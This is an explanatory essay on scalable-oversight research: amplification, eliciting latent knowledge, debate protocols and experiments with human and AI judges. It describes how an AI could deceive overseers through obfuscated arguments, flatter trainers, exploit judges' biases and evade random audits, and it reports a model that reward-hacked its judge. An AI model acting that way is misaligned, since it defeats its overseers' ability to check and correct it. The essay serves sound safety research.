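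Christiano's third case is reasoning that works but is unlike anything people do. His example is a rule that forecasts whether the stock market will rise today by filling in a table of numbers. Each row and column stands for an uncertain statement, and the entry in row i and column j behaves like the probability that statements i and j are both true. Among the tables that satisfy the constraints on such probabilities, the rule picks the one with the largest determinant and uses its top left entry as the forecast.

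With two statements the arithmetic is simple. Let the first be that the market will rise, with unknown probability p, and the second be something already known to be true. The chance that both are true is then p as well, so the table is

| | Market rises | Known fact |
|---|---|---|
| Market rises | p | p |
| Known fact | p | 1 |

Its determinant is p × 1 − p × p = p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. With no other information, the rule forecasts a probability of one half, as a sensible person would.

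With a thousand statements, the table has a million entries, and nobody has written down what the rows mean. If the forecasts keep coming true, the overseer can easily learn to trust the top left corner. But other entries may be just as accurate, and one of them might indicate that a particular bank is about to fail. To learn this, the overseer has to guess what the rows stand for. Christiano hoped that the overseer could recognise the right guess because it would explain both why the table obeys its constraints and why its forecasts are good. He called this discussion "pretty speculative" and was much more worried about computations that "just work" than about an AI that designs its successor by reasoning people could follow.

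An exchange about the definition illustrated the difficulty with Ramanujan, a mathematician who famously stated theorems he had not proved. If we have checked many of his theorems and found them true, we may trust his intuition on theorems we can't check, as long as "his intuition is reliable" was more plausible from the start than "his intuition is reliable only where we can check it". The successful checks can't help us choose between these two hypotheses, because both predict them equally well. If the first seemed twenty times as likely as the second before any checking, it is still twenty times as likely after a thousand successes, which leaves the second a chance of about 5 per cent. We can accept that risk with a human mathematician, but it is more serious with a system that might have been accurate in order to win our trust.

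### Facts that nobody can check

In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) turned these worries into a doubt about his own method. He imagines a model that predicts what Alice will say next, which we can train by comparing its predictions with her words. To predict well, the model may build a detailed representation of what she is thinking, but we can't check any report it gives of her thoughts, so we have no obvious way to train it to report them honestly. He calls information accessible if we can check it, or if the simplest model that provides what we can check would also provide it, and inaccessible otherwise. For example, it is harder to check who really controls money than what a bank statement says, and we can check whether an argument is convincing without being able to check whether it is correct.

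He worried more about intuition than about science. A scientific theory may also be supported only by its track record, but theories tend to be simple. The feeling that some piece of code will be hard to maintain comes from many small lessons learned over years, and the person who has it can say little more in its defence than that it has usually been right.

In the essay, the good behaviour that nobody can recognise is a plan that would benefit people. For every plan an AI could use to gain power for some arbitrary purpose, there may be a similar plan that would serve people just as effectively. But people benefit only if somebody can tell that the second plan is good for them. If the AI has the information needed to tell but we can't access it, we will reject the plan or never hear of it, and an AI with a simpler goal may get ahead of us.

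Further training, the natural way to get the model to answer questions about Alice's thoughts, may not make it honest. Suppose we reward true answers where we can check and plausible, consistent ones where we can't. A model that reports honestly would do well, but so would one that works out which answer will most please the trainers. The second strategy may even be simpler to learn, since it needs no machinery for putting Alice's thoughts into words. Both models behave alike wherever we can check, and if the truth sometimes looks slightly wrong to us, the model that tries to please us will score higher.

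Christiano did not find it very plausible that amplification or debate alone could keep AI safe at every level of ability, because sooner or later a model would acquire knowledge that the amplified team never produces. In the terms of his earlier work, the gap between accessible and inaccessible information is an obstruction. He knew of no approach that handled this problem better, and still considered iterated amplification by far the best concrete strategy to develop. But he saw a significant chance that the eventual solution would look entirely different and make most of the details of amplification obsolete.

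### Getting the knowledge out

Christiano proposed one remedy in 2020 under the name "learning the prior", which Beth Barnes and others later called imitative generalisation. An amplified team is short of what a neural network picks up from millions of examples, so the idea is to search for a text, z, that would give the team the same knowledge. The search looks for the z that maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z),

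where P is the judgement of people or of an amplified team. The first term measures how plausible they find the text as a description of the world. The second adds up how well they would have predicted each known outcome yᵢ from its circumstances xᵢ if they believed the text. People who have the best text then judge new cases with its help, and a fast model learns to imitate them.

Suppose an AI that has studied thousands of negotiations advises a client to accept today's offer. Ordinary training would leave its knowledge in the network's weights. The search would instead produce a handbook, with entries on what a late concession or an unusual silence tends to mean. A superstition that happened to fit the records would score lower because it is implausible, and the client could see which entries supported the advice.

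A handbook of a million faint regularities would be too long for anyone to read, so the method still needs an amplified team to consult it. The method also helps only if the knowledge fits in a text of reasonable length. If the network's weights contain something that no text of similar size captures, the company that uses the weights directly will have the better negotiator. So under this proposal, amplification alone still doesn't absorb what a network learns from data, and the method relies on an unproved assumption that people could write that knowledge down.

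At the end of 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published a report on "eliciting latent knowledge" at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded that year. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage would then look perfect to us, even though the AI's internal state reflected the theft. The problem is to train a reporter that translates this internal state into an honest answer to "Is the diamond still there?", rather than working out what a person watching the screen would say.

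*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers a natural response from supporters of amplification: use AI to help people understand more until they can see what the AI sees. Its counterexample is a world in which training finds useful ways of thinking more efficiently than any process of human research and explanation could. In that world, an overseer always understands less than the AI, even with help. The report sought a method that would work even in the worst case, and none of its proposals survived every counterexample.

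In some of its later work, ARC asks whether the problem has a solution at all. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses a test for prime numbers to show what a hopeless case might look like. To test a number n, the tester picks a smaller number a at random and checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every choice of a. So does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, but for a different reason. It passes because 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, the numbers one below those factors. Someone who saw only the results of this test could not tell 561 from a prime, just as someone who saw only the screen could not tell a diamond from a picture of one. Other quick tests can tell 561 from a prime, but ARC worries that there may be no quick test to distinguish some mechanisms inside an AI.

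ARC is currently working on a more basic problem, how to predict a network's behaviour from its weights. Its *Competing with sampling* illustrates the aim with a detector that marks outputs as catastrophic or not. If one output in ten million is catastrophic, a developer who tries a million inputs has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. ARC wants to estimate such risks from the network's structure at least as well as one could by trying inputs. It reports progress on networks with random weights and on trained networks with two layers, both very different from the systems that companies sell.

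Even if this succeeds, the plan needs a standard of good behaviour. ARC lists "something to align to" among the missing ingredients, meaning a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, however slow or impractical it would be to compute. Christiano once hoped that HCH would provide one. A decade after his first essays on amplification, his successors at ARC still have not settled on one.

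### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Knowledge that nobody can state may still be teachable. The best evidence comes from a chess study by Lisa Schut and colleagues, published in PNAS in 2025. They worked with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person.

The researchers first searched AlphaZero's internal representations for concepts, meaning directions in its network that separate the positions it steers towards from those it avoids. Most of these were of no use, so they kept only concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. They also required that a weaker version of the program could learn a concept from example positions, and took this as a sign that it could be taught. Four leading grandmasters then solved positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's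 choices in such positions, and solved new positions for the same concepts. All four did better in the last stage than in the first.

The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's moves and how it expected the game to continue, but were given no verbal rules describing the concepts. Some of what they learned carried over to positions they had never seen. So experts can learn to recognise the merit of at least some moves they would misjudge at first, and examples can teach them this where reasons cannot. This suggests that the client with the unexplained advice could study many well-chosen cases, instead of asking the AI for its reasons, and develop some of the same feel for them.

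The study had only four players, and all of them went through the same three stages. There was no comparison group that practised on the same positions without seeing AlphaZero's choices, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from practice. Schut and colleagues also filtered for concepts that another player could learn, so their success doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is learnable. And the grandmasters had good reason to take AlphaZero's moves as correct, because it wins. Someone studying an AI's advice on economic policy could develop a feel for it in the same way, but be learning the AI's mistakes.

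It is also unclear how a team of short-lived copies would use teaching by example, since each copy would have to study the examples again. The trained assistant could keep what it learned, but the skill would then again be stored in a network's weights, and its overseers would have to study the examples themselves to know whether it had learned the right thing.

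## Whether a team can tell a sound argument from a flawed one

A team that can't work out a good plan or learn the skill behind it may still be able to judge the case for the plan. Christiano described this problem in Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, with people in place of AI. A consumer has to choose between financial products, and the only people who understand them are professionals who don't care about the consumer or the truth. The consumer has little time and no background in finance, but controls what the professionals get paid for. For example, the consumer could ask one of them to recommend a product and another to argue against it, and pay whichever is more persuasive. Christiano asked whether any arrangement would lead to choices nearly as good as the professionals would make if they cared.

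People who train an AI are in a similar position, because they decide what to reward. Christiano suggested testing arrangements with real experts and laypeople in sessions of two to eight hours. But success with people might not carry over to AI. Human experts tend to keep to the norms of polite discussion even when breaking them would help them win, and they may not be very good at deception. An AI's way of thinking may also be much stranger to its overseers than a physicist's is to an undergraduate.

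### Judging arguments and producing them

Some invented numbers illustrate why Christiano thought a group able to evaluate arguments would also be able to build them. Suppose a proof needs twenty steps, and one in fifty of the steps a copy suggests is useful. A team that can't tell which suggestions are useful has about one chance in 10³⁴ of assembling the proof by luck. A team that can judge each suggestion as it comes needs about fifty suggestions per step, or a thousand in all.

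But the second team has to be able to judge unfinished work. A half-finished search for the factors of a large number gives no sign of whether it is close to finding them, so checking the factors remains far easier than finding them.

An argument for an unfamiliar plan often falls between these cases. A reader can usually tell whether a step follows from the one before, but has no quick test for the whole argument.

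### One path through the tree

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, gives the judge a second AI that looks for flaws in the first one's claims. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, gave the example of someone asking where to go on holiday in her AXRP interview with Daniel Filan. One debater names a place, and the other objects that the person's passport won't be ready in time. The first replies that a faster passport service exists and costs less than the extra airfare to the rival destination, so the judge only has to compare two prices.

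An amplified team would have passed every subquestion about the holiday to some copy. In a debate, the debaters choose a single path down the same tree of questions, so a tree with ten levels takes only ten moves, however many questions are on its lowest level. The judge also doesn't have to work out how to divide the question, which Wentworth thought people do badly.

*A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* recommends that a debater who changes the subject when challenged should lose at once, and that whoever is right about the final narrow question should win the whole debate. One step can decide the debate because the critic could have attacked any step and chose this one, so the critic presumably had no better objection.

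Debate works only if the critic would find a flaw if there were one, so Barnes thought a judge learns little from reading a single transcript. The hope is that training on many debates will produce strong critics, and that debaters will learn to give true answers because these are easier to defend.

She agreed that the most convincing argument might be invalid. Developers could forbid certain kinds of rhetoric, add monitors who watch for anything suspicious, or avoid training the debaters to be as persuasive as possible. She thought most of the problems people notice first were fixable, but was not confident about the method as a whole. It appealed to her partly because it seemed close to the best one could expect. She found it hard to see what would work if people don't even slightly favour the truth when two equally able debaters disagree.

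### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports on debates held in 2020 with people as the debaters. Debaters who knew a good deal of physics argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew little. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to use an ambiguous word early in the debate and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. With AI debaters, the opponent could question a copy of the debater saved when it used the word, which would not know how the debate had continued. People can't be copied, so the researchers suggested bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part.

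They found no way to stop one strategy, the obfuscated argument. This is a long argument that both debaters know is wrong somewhere, although neither can say where. Suppose a dishonest debater has to defend a false claim, F. The debater picks a related statement, A, that seems as likely to be true as false, and claims both that A is true and that F follows from A. One of these claims must be wrong, because a false statement can't follow from a true one. But somebody who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack.

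Using a slightly more careful version of this trick, the debater can keep splitting each claim in two so that each stage has exactly one false claim. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the false one. After twenty rounds there are more than a million.

RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, is another example. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater could say that it is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is wrong, but would have to learn something about the factors to say which. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool a judge, because the honest debater might explain that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. They were more worried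 by the physics arguments, where they saw no easy way to tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one.

Honest arguments also became very long once the debaters had to justify every intuition to a layperson. One honest argument tree had about thirty statements when less than half of it had been written out. At the lowest level, the two sides sometimes disagreed only about whether a statement was 96 per cent likely or nearly certain, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure to side with the honest debater. Even 99 per cent may not be enough, because if a sound argument needs thirty independent steps and the judge is 99 per cent sure of each, the judge should be only about 74 per cent sure of the conclusion (0.99³⁰).

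The judge sees much the same thing whether the argument is sound or flawed. One debater presents a long argument and says that mistakes are unlikely, while the other says that there must be one somewhere. An experienced physicist may know which debater is right because one approach feels messy and the other clean, but can't put this skill into words well enough to prove to the judge who is right.

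Barnes expected amplification to have the same problem. Its equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a way of dividing a question into subquestions the model can't answer. If the team gets a wrong answer this way, it can't always tell its tree of subquestions from a good one without working through all of it. She and Christiano concluded that people can trust a long argument only if somebody could feasibly find a single flaw in it, or if it remains correct unless it contains many flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

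### Writing the argument out in full

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring a debater to write out every step. In the simplest version, one AI writes the complete argument, a second AI, the critic, points to a step it considers wrong, and a person checks only that step. The argument stands if the critic challenges no step or if the challenged step turns out to be right.

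In one example, a language model drafts a legal contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage matters, but no company can pay lawyers to read each draft in full during training. With this method, a lawyer reads a fixed number of passages however long the contract is. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater, who can win with a reasonable amount of computation even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

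The paper also covers matters of judgement, on which people often disagree. Suppose a researcher asks an AI whether caffeine helps students learn, and the AI leaves out a study because of its methods. The AI must estimate what share of people would agree that the study is flawed, say three quarters. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study. The AI wins if close to three quarters of them judge it flawed, and the critic wins otherwise.

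In this version, the number of ratings grows with K², where K measures how far the final answer can move when the verdicts on individual questions shift a little. It does not grow with the length of the argument. With K = 1, the published protocol still requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step (192 × 150² × log 100). Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose these constants to make the proof work, and a practical version would need far fewer ratings.

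The main limitation is that a person must be able to check the whole argument, given enough time. The debaters must also be able to predict what a person would say about any step, and the person must be right. A contract that is hard to check only because it is long can meet these conditions, but an answer that rests on skill often can't. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an AI may have a short line of reasoning that it can follow, while the version people can follow is far too long to write. For example, a translator might choose a phrase in a second but need a book to defend the choice to somebody who speaks neither language.

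### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate tries to keep the short path through the tree without requiring the critic to find the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call the two AIs Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator. Leaving out some details, the protocol works like this:

1. Alice answers a question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer to it is yes.
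2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the case for her answer into subclaims.
3. Bob says how likely each subclaim is, and how likely the various combinations of them are.
4. Alice gains if these new estimates point in the direction she predicted, and loses if they point the other way.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the last three steps repeat for that subclaim. At the lowest level, human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

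Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither AI knows which. In the original form of debate, Bob had to name the false one. Now he can say that each subclaim is 90 per cent likely to be true and that exactly one is false, and so consistently reject Alice's conclusion. Whichever subclaim she picks is probably true, so his estimate is only ten percentage points off. If she does the same at the next level, his error falls to about one point. Alice earns rewards by showing that Bob's estimates are wrong in a particular direction, and she can't do that without knowing where the flaw is.

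Similarly, a code reviewer who can't find a bug may still distrust a tangled section and ask for tests.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who keeps her average reward low and needs only somewhat more computation than she does. But a dishonest Bob can use the same strategy against an honest Alice. Suppose her conclusion requires ten subclaims, all of which are true. Bob says that each is 90 per cent likely to be true and that exactly one is false. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only ten percentage points off on each subclaim, so Alice can't gain much by exposing him.

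The protocol therefore needs an assumption called stability to guarantee that an honest Alice wins. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. The argument with ten necessary subclaims has ρ = 10, because a 10 per cent chance of error in each can make the conclusion certainly false.

An argument that rests on a lot of evidence can do better. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works. Overturning any two of those eight would remove the majority, but overturning only one would not. If we pick the two at random, each of the eight has a one in four chance of being overturned, so ρ is 4, although there are twelve studies.

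If a debate has d levels, trainers need to see around ρᵈ debates before honesty clearly earns more reward. For five levels, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10. Honest Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim herself.

The protocol may reject a sound argument if it isn't stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they would rather lose a good argument than accept a bad one. This protects the judge from bad arguments but doesn't solve the problem Barnes and Christiano described, of telling a long, delicate and honest argument from an obfuscated one. The protocol still can't reach a good plan whose merit depends on every step of an argument, much as a cautious overseer can't reach a brilliant accelerator design whose value they can't foresee.

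The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that ordinary training would find him. It constructs him by a procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires the right answers. The bound on his size also includes the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. With twelve studies as subclaims, this factor is about 69 billion, so the guarantee is useful only if Alice divides each claim into a few parts.

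### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

Debate depends on one of the two AIs arguing for the truth. Christiano noticed that people pose the same problem when he explored ways to combine arguments with bets on what a judge would believe after reflection. If both players want the judge to answer yes to a yes-or-no question, nobody will tell her why she should say no. He thought such schemes rely on enough experts wanting to argue for the truth for its own sake.

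Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, look for methods that need only one AI, which the judge doesn't have to trust. They study computations that depend on many human judgements and call a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction of those judgements change. The judge can then check a random sample of the judgements. If the result can be wrong only when at least 1 per cent of the judgements are wrong, then for any wrong result, a sample of 500 will include a wrong judgement more than 99 per cent of the time. The AI must not change its answers once it knows which ones the judge will check. Where later questions depend on earlier answers, some versions therefore make the AI send a kind of digital fingerprint of all its answers at the start.

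No such method can work for every computation. If a result depends on a million judgements and one mistake can reverse it, a sample of 500 will miss the mistake 99.95 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues argue that such a result doesn't mean much anyway, because human judgements are prone to error. That seems right for a survey of medical studies, but it is less reassuring for the contract with the misplaced comma, because the comma matters whether or not people notice it.

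### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs are extremely fragile, because one wrong line can invalidate a proof even if its other million lines are correct. If the proof is written formally, a computer can check every line. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debates might require proofs in Lean for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

Their own work shows why this could help. An earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because of how they defined stability, and the July 2026 version credits three of its authors with finding and correcting the mistake. For the doubly-efficient method, the 2023 paper came with a Lean proof of a main theorem, and it tells readers who are unsure to trust the numbers in the Lean version.

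The Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem has 13 million lines, far more than a person could usefully read, but mathematicians can accept it. To that extent, people can already recognise that something is correct without anyone following all of it. But they know what the proof is supposed to show, because a person wrote the theorem in one line that others can read.

A valid proof can't by itself establish that an AI's behaviour is good. Suppose an AI designs a flood wall for a town and proves that the wall will hold back five metres of water. The proof shows that this follows from certain equations and assumptions about the soil. A computer can't confirm from the proof that the assumptions fit this riverbank, or that the town would rather have the wall than spend the money on a school.

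Somebody could write a formula for what is good for the town and have the AI prove that its plan scores highest. The townspeople would then have to judge whether the formula was right, and writing down exactly what people want is the task Christiano hoped to avoid. Similarly, Lean can confirm each intermediate theorem that Claude proved on the way to Fermat's Last Theorem, but it can't show which of them are important enough to be worth knowing.

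Formal proof can still reduce how much a team has to check. If a computer has verified the engineering, people can spend their time on the soil and the school, though nobody has an exact standard for judging those parts of the argument.

### What judges have got right

Researchers have mostly tested judges on questions with known answers. In an experiment by Ought (2020), experts who had read a whole text rated claims about it, and a claim counted as true or false only if an expert was at least 90 per cent sure. Other participants each saw one subclaim from an argument, some supporting quotes and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Their estimates exposed some of the false claims, but the participants disagreed a good deal about individual steps.

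In later experiments, the debaters could often read a story that the judge could not. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had skilled human debaters argue over questions about such stories. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent of the time after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. The following year, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. After these debates, human judges were right 88 per cent of the time and weaker models acting as judges 76 per cent, compared with 60 and 48 per cent without help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then reported the first clear gain from training models to debate, which earlier attempts had failed to show.

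In these experiments the judge's main handicap was not having read the story, which a debater could quote. This is much less of a handicap than being unable to understand the subject. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when weak models judged strong ones without a hidden text, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the weak model answer on its own.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, by Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025), estimated how the success of supervision would change with the gap in ability. It considered chains of AI systems in which each supervises a somewhat stronger one, as in iterated amplification. One estimate was for a gap of 400 points on the scale used to rate chess players, at which the weaker player would score about 9 per cent on average. Even with the best number of links in the chain, supervision would succeed an estimated 51.7 per cent of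 the time in debate and about 10 per cent when the task was to notice a hidden weakness in code. These figures come from games and a fitted model, so the difference between the tasks is more informative than the exact percentages.

Newer studies suggest that debate helps only if the judge has a minimum level of ability. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested models on code, logic and mathematics, and found that debate beat one-sided advice only when the weaker judge was above a certain threshold. The successful pairs included Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash. An amplified team has to start from a person, so this is encouraging where that person is already a competent judge. It offers little hope where the person understands almost nothing of the argument, unless the argument can be divided into steps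 the person can follow.

### What happens when the debaters learn to please the judge

Training makes judging harder because the debaters adapt to the judge. Having a model write several answers and keeping the one the judge likes best imitates this effect with little compute. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* reports that choosing among ten answers raised accuracy by 20 to 40 per cent on tasks that included programming problems, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean. But in some cases the chosen answers exploited the judge's weaknesses, and adding more rounds of debate then helped. Selecting better criticisms as well as better answers made no clear difference, so most of the benefit came from having to answer a critic at all.

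In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers saw the same danger when they trained a model on mathematics problems with another model as the judge. The judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers rose only for a while and then fell. The model had learned to write answers that looked right to the judge. Training two models to debate reduced this problem. The researchers could see the problem only because they knew the correct answers. On questions without known answers, such as those about economic policy, they would have seen only the rising scores.

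Early results for prover-estimator debate are less promising. Guan and Hou (2026) built what they describe in *When Debate Fails* as the first complete version, using language models trained on long reading tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory but still report that the incentives were misaligned. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that both sides play well enough and does not show that training will get them there.

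### Arguments that mislead every copy

If a judge is made up of many copies, an argument that misleads one copy will probably mislead them all, and voting then doesn't help. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* uses the term "security amplification" for the attempt to deal with this by reducing the number of inputs that would make the whole group "go insane". The FAQ's example is a strangely compelling argument that makes well-meaning copies behave unpredictably or act against their operator's wishes.

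Arguments that would mislead the judge may be rare, but training can steer a model towards them. If one argument in a billion would mislead the judge, a million chosen at random would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including one. A model trained for the judge's approval gets a reward each time it comes a little closer to such an argument, so it may find one much sooner.

Christiano's remedy was to show each copy so little that no copy sees a whole dangerous argument. This may help against a speech that sways people by its overall force, but it does nothing against an obfuscated argument, where almost every piece is true and harmless and people can see the flaw only if they look at the right piece. Smaller pieces also make the tree larger, so there are more places where the flaw could be.

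A debater can exploit shared prejudices even without a clever argument. Suppose people tend to reject any claim that sounds gloomy. Alice can phrase her subclaims to take advantage of this. If Bob predicts what people will say, his estimates may contradict one another, and Alice gains by pointing this out. If he reports what is true, the final human verdict counts against him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems that future protocols should address. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. That would help if the gloomy wording caused the mistake, but not if everybody shared the same false belief.

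The FAQ also describes a form of deterrence. The amplified team would pick some of the new model's actions at random, examine the reasons for them in great detail, and punish the model severely for anything subversive. If the team examines one action in a hundred, the penalty has to be more than 99 times what the model gains from an undetected deception. The FAQ compares the team to a tax inspector, who can keep most companies honest by auditing a few of them thoroughly.

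But the team can penalise only what its audit uncovers. The FAQ assumes that the team is stronger than the model it audits, because distillation never gives the new model all of the team's ability. That helps with a lie that the model understands and the team can trace. An obfuscated argument may contain a flaw that even the model could not find, so being stronger than the model doesn't guarantee that the team will find it. The team could reject every argument it can't check in full or test by sampling, but it would then also reject sound arguments of the same kind, including some for good plans.
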